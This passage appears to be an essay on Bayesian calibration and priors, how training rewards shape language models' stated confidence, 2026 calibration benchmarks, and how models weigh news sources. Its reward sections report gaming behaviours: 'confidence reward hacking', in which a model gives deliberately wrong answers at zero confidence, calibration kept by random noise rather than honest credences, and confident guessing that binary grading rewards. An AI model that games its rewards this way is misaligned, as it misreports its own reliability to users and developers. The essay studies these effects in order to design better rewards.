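Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, answers that nobody observes an infinite sequence. If a prior gives some probability to every finite run of digits, then however many digits the agent has seen of a sequence on which it fails, some sequence on which it succeeds begins with the same digits. No observation could therefore show which kind it is facing. Huttegger also rejects the inference that a set of sequences deserves some probability because it is typical in Belot's sense. Nielsen and Stewart's *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* gives a supporting example. In endless tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but the set of sequences in which it does so is meagre.

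Nielsen and Stewart think a more careful version of Belot's charge survives this, namely that modesty should be permitted, not required. They answer this version, following the philosopher Adam Elga, by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many incompatible events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Bruno de Finetti had already rejected the rule because it does not allow a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. Without the rule, a coherent agent may give some probability to its own failure. Ruobin Gong and colleagues object that these supposedly modest credences can be deceptive, meaning they approach certainty in a false hypothesis.

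Huttegger's answer seems the most useful for real machines, whose records will always be finite. But it doesn't excuse the machine that trusted its source at 95%. That machine also had a finite record, of thirty errors in a hundred answers, yet it went wrong because its prior had excluded the truth.

### When opinions merge

A theorem supports priors that rule out fewer possibilities. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two coherent reasoners who watch the same stream of evidence will come to agree about its future if they "agree on what events are possible" (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). The reasoners may start with very different probabilities, as long as neither gives zero to anything the other thinks could happen.

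QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic who first puts a coin's chance of heads at 11% and an optimist who puts it at 89%. Neither rules out any range of values. After 386 heads in 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss were 63.5% and 64.7%, but their views of the distant future merged more slowly. The theorem is about the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, and this gap fell from 99 percentage points to 23. For the event that the long-run share of heads is above 64%, the sceptic still gave a probability of about 41% and the optimist about 64%.

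The simulated coin had a 65% chance of heads, and neither reasoner had given any probability to exactly 65%, since each had spread its credence over a continuous range. They found the truth because they had given some probability to every interval around it, however narrow. Belot reports a proof by the statistician David Freedman that this is enough to find the truth when each observation has finitely many possible results. With infinitely many, it isn't enough, and reasoners with typical priors fail to find typical truths.

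If one machine is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and another is certain of 70%, their estimates will never move closer, however many tosses they see. They disagree about which long-run frequencies are possible, but both assign a positive probability to every finite run of tosses, so neither ever sees a result it had ruled out.

Merging does not guarantee truth either. Two machines that are both certain of the 95% source agree from the start and are equally overconfident. The theorem also covers only disagreements that future observations would expose. Belot gives the example of someone who learns the result of every toss of a coin, and so learns its bias, but never finds out whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Future evidence may likewise never reveal Caesar's motives.

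### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that no learning method finds the truth in every world. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last, so on average it is wrong half the time.

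Wolpert inferred that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, so a method that expects the past to continue would do no better than one that expects the opposite. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average gives every history the same weight, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. For example, if a breakfast can be tasty or not on each of three mornings, there are eight possible histories. If all eight are equally likely, the chance of a tasty third breakfast is still 50% after two tasty ones. In such a world, only a forecaster who always said 50% would be calibrated, but Wolpert's theorems give no reason to think that our world is like this.

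The No Free Lunch theorems show that a method which works from data alone must contain an inductive bias, just as the learner with eight cases to label needed a preference among rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that users of many standard methods supply this bias as a model, and that mathematicians can prove such methods do well relative to the model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no model has an absolute justification, since each one fails to fit some situations. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a method's performance as how well two lists of numbers align, each with an entry for every possible truth. Roughly, one list describes the method's assumptions and the other describes the problems it meets. A machine can't choose those problems, and has to use its assumptions to learn about them.

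### Universal priors and the choice of reference machine

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some probability to every pattern a computer program could generate. It favours patterns with short programs, because each extra binary digit in a program halves its weight. A program's length depends on the programming language or, in the theory's terms, on the "reference machine" that runs it.

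For prediction alone, the choice of reference machine matters little in the long run. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence is at most proportional to the length of its shortest program, and that changing the reference machine changes this length only by a constant. But with a badly chosen reference machine, the shortest program can be so long that the bound exceeds the number of predictions the system will ever make, and then it guarantees nothing.

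The choice of prior can be ruinous for an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They build a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI, say, 99% sure that any departure from some fixed policy will bring zero reward forever. AIXI then expects a departure to earn at most 1% of the best possible reward, so it follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. While it follows the policy, it gets no evidence about what a departure would bring, so it remains 99% sure.

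This agent is coherent, gives some probability to every computable environment, and learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Its false belief is about actions it never takes. A repair machine with a similar false belief about untried suppliers would keep buying bearings from the same firm and never find out that the others were just as good. Leike and Hutter note that designers can reduce the problem by making the agent explore or by building in optimism about the unknown. Both are additional assumptions that do not follow from coherence.

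### Calibration by randomising

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence if it chooses its forecasts partly at random. The adversary may know the forecaster's method, but must choose each day's weather without seeing that day's random choice. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to decide between 49% and 51%. An adversary that wants snow whenever the forecast is below 50% can't tell which days those will be, so both forecasts get about the same share of snowy days. If that share isn't close to 50%, the forecaster shifts to another pair of nearby forecasts. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) notes that a version Foster published in 1999 needs only two nearby forecasts at a time, and that no forecaster can succeed in this game without some randomness.

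*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that such a method exists. If the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, it could announce the true chance of rain every day, so each strategy has a good reply. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem covers finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It implies that if every strategy has a good reply, a single randomised strategy does equally well against all of them. Hart also shows that N³ days are enough to keep the calibration error down to 1/N, so a thousand days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for an error of one point.

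The forecaster needs no knowledge of the weather to do this. If snow falls every second day, a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between forecasting 49% and 51% is calibrated to within about a point and has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who noticed the pattern would get a perfect score of zero. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that the added noise makes the predictions less accurate on every sequence. The forecaster is also no longer reporting its credences, because nothing it has learned since the previous evening favours 49% over 51%. A developer who rewarded a machine for calibration alone could therefore end up with one that had learned only to keep its record calibrated.

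### How much evidence an assertion needs

A machine with well-calibrated credences still has to decide what to assert. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this kind of decision requires a value judgement. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should require more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the danger of such mistakes "inductive risk".

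Suppose a machine is 60% sure that a pump's bearing is failing, and may report only "failing" or "sound". At the earlier costs of $400 for a neglected failure and $100 for a new bearing, the owner should replace the bearing if the machine is more than 25% sure it is failing. If a new bearing costs $300 instead, the threshold is 75%. The machine therefore needs to know the costs to decide whether 60% is enough to report "failing".

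Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same hypothesis bears on many decisions, and the consequences of error differ among them, so no single threshold for acceptance would suit them all. Jeffrey's advice is easier for a machine to follow than for a person, since a machine can attach a probability to every claim it makes.

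Rudner had anticipated this argument, and replied that a scientist who reports 60% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 60%. A defender of Jeffrey can say that a credence is a state the reasoner is in, and that this doesn't require accepting anything further. That is a good answer for an ideal reasoner. But a limited reasoner has to stop calculating at some point, and on Omohundro's account it stops when the benefit of more thought would no longer justify the resources used. The accuracy of the 60% then depends partly on what the machine stands to lose by being wrong.

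Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that values also affect the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Someone anxious not to miss a danger would count more of the borderline cases as cancer, and someone anxious to avoid needless regulation would count fewer. Any probability that dioxin is harmful would depend on that choice. A machine could assign each borderline slide a probability instead of a category, which would remove some of the problem. It would still have to decide how many slides to examine and how closely, and the people who set its goals would already have influenced that decision.

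## How training makes or breaks a model's calibration

A language model's calibration depends partly on how developers score its output during training. A score based on the probabilities the model assigns can push them towards the true frequencies. If developers count only right answers, they don't reward the model for expressing uncertainty, and the training can damage calibration it already had.

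### What next-word prediction rewards

The logarithmic penalty used in pre-training is a proper scoring rule, so misplaced confidence raises the average penalty. If one continuation follows in 75% of a large set of cases and a single alternative follows in the rest, a model that gives the common continuation a 90% probability has an average penalty of 0.65. Giving it 75% would cut the penalty to 0.56, the lowest possible average.

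*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends this to whole texts. If a model gives too much total probability to the texts it individually rates above a chosen threshold, it could lower its penalty by multiplying those texts' probabilities by a factor slightly below 1 and rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1. So a model whose training has reached a minimum has no such error, provided the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment. This is a weak form of calibration because it covers one threshold, not every level of confidence.

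This calibration is also about what people write, which isn't always true. If 70 of 100 passages give the capital of Australia as Canberra and 30 give it as Sydney, the best predictor of those passages assigns 30% to Sydney. Text is more reliable for exam questions, because most printed answers are right. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) includes an early measurement of calibration on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D. After pre-training, those probabilities closely matched how often the answers were right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

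Kalai and colleagues prove that even a well-calibrated predictor of text will unavoidably state some falsehoods. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can do no better than spread its probability over 365 dates. If it picks a date from those probabilities, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The sentence it writes will sound as confident as any other, even though the probabilities are calibrated. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid the error, but it would be a very poor predictor of text.

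Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such errors should be by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They rely on Alan Turing's idea that if 20% of the items in a large sample appear only once, about 20% of further draws will be items the sample missed. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Models make few such errors on facts that appear repeatedly, such as the capitals of countries.

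Post-training is supposed to remove these errors, but some remain. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A reader could tell that the model was guessing only by comparing its answers.

### How rewards for right answers sharpen confidence

Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming often gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model accurately gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If it picks its answer at random with those probabilities, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of writing A towards 100%, although the evidence for A is no stronger. After this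 training, the model's probability of writing an answer no longer matches the chance that the answer is right.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Expected accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of all the correct responses, so a model can reach the maximum by putting all its probability on a single correct response. Unless training separately rewards variety, nothing prevents this. The certainty is harmless on the training questions, where the response is right, but it tends to carry over to slightly different questions, where the response may be wrong.

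Ma and colleagues also measured how training affects confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a reward for correctness alone. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Ordinary calibration error can shrink during such training because the model gets more answers right, so they also used a version that counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. That error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The training made an already badly overconfident model moderately more overconfident.

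### Repairing confidence with supervised training

Xie and colleagues tried to reverse the damage. They used the yes-or-no method, in which the model answers and then judges whether its answer is correct. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Its confidence stayed near zero on groups of answers that were mostly wrong and jumped to nearly one when accuracy passed a certain level.

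They trained copies of this model further on the same data in three ways. One copy had supervised training with the same logarithmic penalty as in pre-training, another had more reinforcement learning, and the third learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives averages over seven tests. Its last column, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC measures resolution, and a figure of 0.5 means confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

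| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Pairs of answers | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training clearly worked best. Xie and colleagues also conclude that the other two methods degraded the model's confidence, but the table only partly supports this. Calibration error fell under both methods, which they attribute to higher accuracy, and AUROC fell only for the model trained on pairs. Because the starting model had already had reinforcement learning, the experiment is better evidence that supervised training improves calibration than that reinforcement learning harms it. The test was also fairly easy, because the training data covered the same seven tasks.

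The improvement helped the model decide when to look things up. Xie and colleagues let it consult a reference text whenever its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. Before the supervised training, the threshold hardly mattered, because the model looked things up for 25% of trivia questions at a threshold of 10% and for 31% at a threshold of 90%. After the training, those figures were under 2% and 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the trained model looked up 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain that looking up every question would have brought.

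Supervised training can also make a model less accurate. When the researchers trained the model on the solutions supplied with a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy on such problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training it on correct solutions it had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to answer when it should admit ignorance. If a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing might earn a point and risks nothing, as students learn from multiple-choice exams. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

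*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy alone.

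Their remedy is a penalty for errors. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t, awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with credence p in its answer can then expect the following if it answers:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering beats abstaining only above the threshold.

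| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% credence | Expected score at 80% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the safe load of a lift. They therefore want each test question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model can then adjust how readily it answers, so one model can be best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, models can't adjust, and a cautious model will score best under some settings and a bold one under others.

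In a test of a simple safeguard against errors, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained when they judged that their two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, because the safeguard sometimes suppressed a lucky guess or other correct answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the safeguard.

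The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but it is harder to say how much of the guessing in actual models comes from leaderboards, since developers can also train on private scores. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer despite the incentive to guess, so a developer can evidently resist that incentive. The penalty is also limited because an answer given under a 75% threshold shows only that the model's credence is probably above 75%, and a user may need to know whether it is 76% or 99%.

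### Rewards that pay for honest confidence

Developers can ask for that number and reward it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues, has the model state a confidence c along with its answer and adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = z − (c − z)²

A right answer stated at 90% earns 0.99, and a wrong one stated at 90% earns −0.81. For a model with credence p in its answer, the expected reward works out as

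expected reward = p² − (c − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest when it states c = p. That maximum is p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward favors both finding the best answer and stating honestly how likely it is to be right.

The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reports 60% confidence in its answer has an expected score of −0.24. It could score 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026), and report that it arises in practice on some questions when the reward permits it.

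Some rewards that include a term for correctness can also favor deliberate errors. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, an honest model with a credence of 50% expects a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a deliberate error is again the better choice. The Brier penalty is safe as long as its weight is no more than that of the correctness term. The logarithmic rule is the natural choice for predicting text, where the model cannot choose which text comes next, but it becomes dangerous when the model also chooses the answer that will be scored.

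Tan and colleagues show that such rewards are closely related to the quiz with a stated threshold. Suppose a model takes the quiz at every threshold t between 0 and 1, answering whenever t is below its stated confidence c and abstaining otherwise. If each threshold is weighted by 2(1 − t), its points add up to 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Other weightings give other rewards that encourage honest confidence, including some that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence.

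In experiments, these rewards improve calibration but have side effects. Ma and colleagues found that the added Brier penalty reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B but left it less accurate at mathematics than training on correctness alone. They explain that confidence and correctness tend to rise together in an overconfident model, so an adjustment that lowers confidence also makes correct answers less likely.

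Ma and colleagues reward correctness and calibration separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The correctness reward adjusts only how it writes the answer, and the calibration reward adjusts only how it writes the confidence. Over five sets of mathematics problems, this reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues object that the method scores confidence by plain distance, which is not a proper scoring rule. The objection is weaker than it would be if confidence were compared only with single answers. The method partly compares confidence with the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the model does best on that comparison by stating roughly that rate.

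Training can lower a model's calibration error without improving its resolution. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same model as it trained with the Brier penalty. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly shifted its confidence between a few high values until the average was about right. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

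Wang and colleagues attribute this to how reinforcement learning explores. A model learns whether a level of confidence is rewarded only by stating it. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 50% before this training. A model that almost never says "20%" therefore can't learn that saying it would be rewarded.

They therefore begin with a round of supervised training in which every level of confidence appears equally often. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and that answer's own score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If the model succeeds in 20% of attempts, a correct answer gets a target of 60% and a wrong one gets 10%. The model learns to state low confidence in its wrong answers without learning to imitate their reasoning. Across 16 sets of problems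 and five methods of reinforcement learning, this step improved calibration and AUROC while accuracy stayed about the same.

Most of these experiments used small open models and questions whose answers a program can check. They show that a developer can train a model to state its confidence much more accurately, but not how many developers of leading models do so.

### The confidence that recent models state

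Outsiders often can't see the output probabilities of commercial models, so most newer tests have the model state its confidence as a number. That number may depend on the wording of the request or on habits picked up from human writing, and it can differ from the model's output probabilities. The tests that follow concern stated confidence, whereas the GPT-4 measurement and the experiment by Xie and colleagues concern output probabilities.

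Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions such as logic puzzles, and underconfident on easy science questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Part of the explanation may be statistical. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones.

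To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues gave the models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. They also asked for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the correct probability. For guesses to be within 1 year, the models' answers averaged 34%, but the correct figure was about 10%.

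The same test shows a clear gain from one change in training. Five of the models were "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and six were ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' guesses had an average chance of success of 54%, and the chat models' had 53%. Perfect guesses would have reached 57%. The reasoning models stated 54% confidence on average and had a calibration error of 0.037, while the chat models stated 67% and had an error of 0.150. The two groups therefore differed almost entirely in how well they judged their own guesses.

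ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A quarter of the questions tested spatial reasoning and a quarter tested exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

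Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and says "25%" every time. This doesn't prove that all five were miscalibrated. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.21, worse than random guessing, because its failures are harder to predict. But no calibrated forecaster can expect a score worse than 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 does indicate poor calibration. Most of its answers came with a confidence either near 25% or above 80%, and it was heavily overconfident about spatial reasoning and about words in books.

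Newer models were not always better in this test, since Flash-Lite was among Google's latest. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Because a Brier score depends on accuracy, resolution and calibration, these comparisons don't show which of the three improved.

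### Better on portraits, worse on proofs

The clearest sign of progress during 2026 comes from a narrow task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 198 portraits to 19 models that can read images. The models had to judge whether each portrait was a real photograph or AI-generated, and state their confidence. Fourteen models took the test in June, and five newly released ones about four weeks later.

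Most of the June models were overconfident, in the worst case by 29 percentage points. Among the July models, the gap between average confidence and accuracy ranged from 5.7 points of underconfidence to 3.3 points of overconfidence, and it was 0.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A small average gap can hide overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out, but resolution, meaning how much more confident a model is when right than when wrong, also improved. It was 8.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.4 for a smaller model in the same family, compared with at most 7.8 among the June models.

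The verdicts were still biased even when confidence was better calibrated. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident on average, and it caught every AI portrait but called 23% of the real photographs fake. Someone who knew these rates could correct for the bias. A "fake" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 4, and no "real" verdict was wrong in the test.

GPT-5.6 did far worse when it had to predict its own success at research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. In August 2026, it gave a probability of success for each one and then tried to solve them. The researchers checked its proofs in Lean, a program that verifies every step, and removed 13 conjectures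 that turned out to be badly stated or already solved, which left 87.

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 | 0% |

The model settled nine open conjectures, which is a considerable achievement, but its forecasts implied that it would settle about 54. Its calibration error was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351. A forecaster who had said "10%" every time would have had a better Brier score, about 0.09. The model's forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 24% of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and 7% of the rest. A mathematician with limited time should therefore have started with the conjectures the model rated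 highest, but ignored the percentages themselves.

Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a complete proof. The model's choice of problems probably made the result look worse. A calibrated forecaster could choose its favourite problems and still be right about them, but one with noisy estimates will tend to choose problems it has overrated. The model might have been less overconfident about a list someone else had chosen. Several of the conjectures were also closely related, so the 87 results are not fully independent.

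A small test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) fits the hard-easy pattern. On simple questions about charts, Claude Fable 5 was right 97% of the time and Grok 4.6 was right 94% of the time, but both stated 89% confidence on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within a point of its accuracy. The questions were harder for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right 84% of the time but stated 98% confidence on average. The test had 34 questions, each in three versions, so these gaps are rough estimates.

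### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting is the best test of credences about things nobody can look up. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI forecasters ("bots") with professionals on the same questions about future events. A tie between a team of bots and a team of professionals would not show that any single model was as well calibrated as a professional, because pooling forecasts cancels some of their errors and an overall score does not separate calibration from resolution. The people who build the bots can also correct them against a growing record of outcomes, and no such record exists for disputes about motives or moral questions.

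## How current language models weigh their sources

On questions with no record of outcomes, a language model's answer depends on what its sources say and how much weight it gives each. Researchers can test that weighting on questions whose answers they know. They ask a model a question, tell it that a particular source gives a different answer, and measure how much the model's answer changes. In tests published in 2026, models usually responded to the source, but often in ways that had little to do with its reliability.

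### Reliable outlets and popular ones

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 670,000 trials in which 13 models answered numeric questions. Some questions came from trivia collections and search logs, and others from old surveys and World Bank statistics that the models were unlikely to have memorised, such as the percentage of Americans in 1973 who thought of God as a judge. After a model answered, the researchers told it that a named news outlet had given a figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three.

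The researchers used 132 real news sites, taking equal numbers from each combination of two reliability levels and three popularity levels. The reliability scores came from a composite of published ratings that largely agree with one another.

The main measure, source discernment, is the rank correlation between the size of a model's update and the reliability of the outlet. It is 1 if more reliable outlets always produce larger updates, and 0 if reliability makes no difference. The 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. When two outlets made the same claim about the same question, the more reliable one moved the model further 51% or 52% of the time, counting ties as half.

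The size of the models' updates correlated more with a source's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), but both correlations are small, so neither swayed the models much. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. But popularity was a poor guide to accuracy among the websites that Google's researchers rated.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found the same leaning with invented sources. They gave 13 open models two contradictory facts about a fictional person, building or event, each attributed to a different source. When the prompt stated a newspaper's circulation or a social media user's number of followers, all 13 models tended to favor the more popular source. This preference is easier to defend than the result with real outlets, because circulation may be mild evidence of quality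 when nothing else is known about a newspaper.

Even a perfect reasoner would score well below 1 on source discernment, because the model's first answer was right in 36.5% of the trials, and a model that knows the answer should keep it whichever outlet contradicts it. The size of an update also depends on the answer's units and its distance from the claim. Comparing matched pairs avoids the problem of units, but the models left their answer unchanged in nearly half of all trials, which creates many ties and pulls that figure towards 50%. These scores therefore exaggerate the failure somewhat, although a model that made real use of source reliability should still have scored above 52%.

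### Better claims and worse ones

A model that ignores its sources can still do well if it recognises good claims. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured this by how much each claim would improve on the model's first answer:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

Truth discernment is the rank correlation between this improvement and the size of the model's update. Suppose the true figure is 20% and the model's first estimate is 22%. A claim of 20% has an improvement of 2 points, and a claim of 60% has an improvement of −38. A discerning model would update on the first claim and ignore the second. A model that adopted every claim would move 2 points for the first and 38 for the second, so its truth discernment would be negative.

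The table gives results for seven of the models. The last column shows how often a model kept a correct answer when an outlet contradicted it.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
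| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have adopted too much of what it was told. It abandoned nearly half of its correct answers, and its answers shifted most in response to the least accurate claims.

Newer and larger models generally did better on truth discernment but not on source discernment. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at telling true claims from false ones, but slightly worse at telling good outlets from bad ones. However, the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on truth, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did better on sources than their "mini" versions. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, so the results do not show whether the pattern continued in models from late 2026.

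Truth discernment also depends on knowledge, since a model that knows nothing about a 1973 survey cannot tell which of two figures is closer to the truth. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, models tended to handle claims better on sets where their own first answers were more accurate (correlation 0.58). This is a problem for developers who connect models to the web to fill gaps in their knowledge, because models are least able to judge what they find on the topics they know least about.

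### Judging a source and using the judgement

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that source discernment lags because it needs knowledge about particular outlets, which training may not supply. But a model could also have that knowledge and fail to use it. To tell the two failures apart, the researchers had each model rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its final answer, and told it to update more for reliable outlets.

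The models' ratings of how reliable outlets were correlated at 0.41 with the outside scores, so the ratings were moderately accurate. The size of the models' updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so the updates followed the ratings only loosely, even when the prompt had just told the models to apply their own judgement. Source discernment under this prompt, measured against the outside scores, was still only 0.089.

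If the two weaknesses simply compounded, the figure should be near 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, but the models reached less than half of that. One possible reason is that they rated each outlet after reading its claim. An implausible claim could lower both the rating and the update, which would correlate them even if the model ignored what it knew about the outlet. If that happened, the 0.46 overstates how well these models use what they know about their sources. Another possible reason is that the 0.41 compares outlets, and ratings in single trials may be noisier.

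Other instructions had mixed effects. Telling a model to treat the task as Bayesian updating helped it distinguish between sources, but also made it update too much overall and abandon more of its correct answers. Asking it to check first whether its original answer was right helped it keep correct answers.

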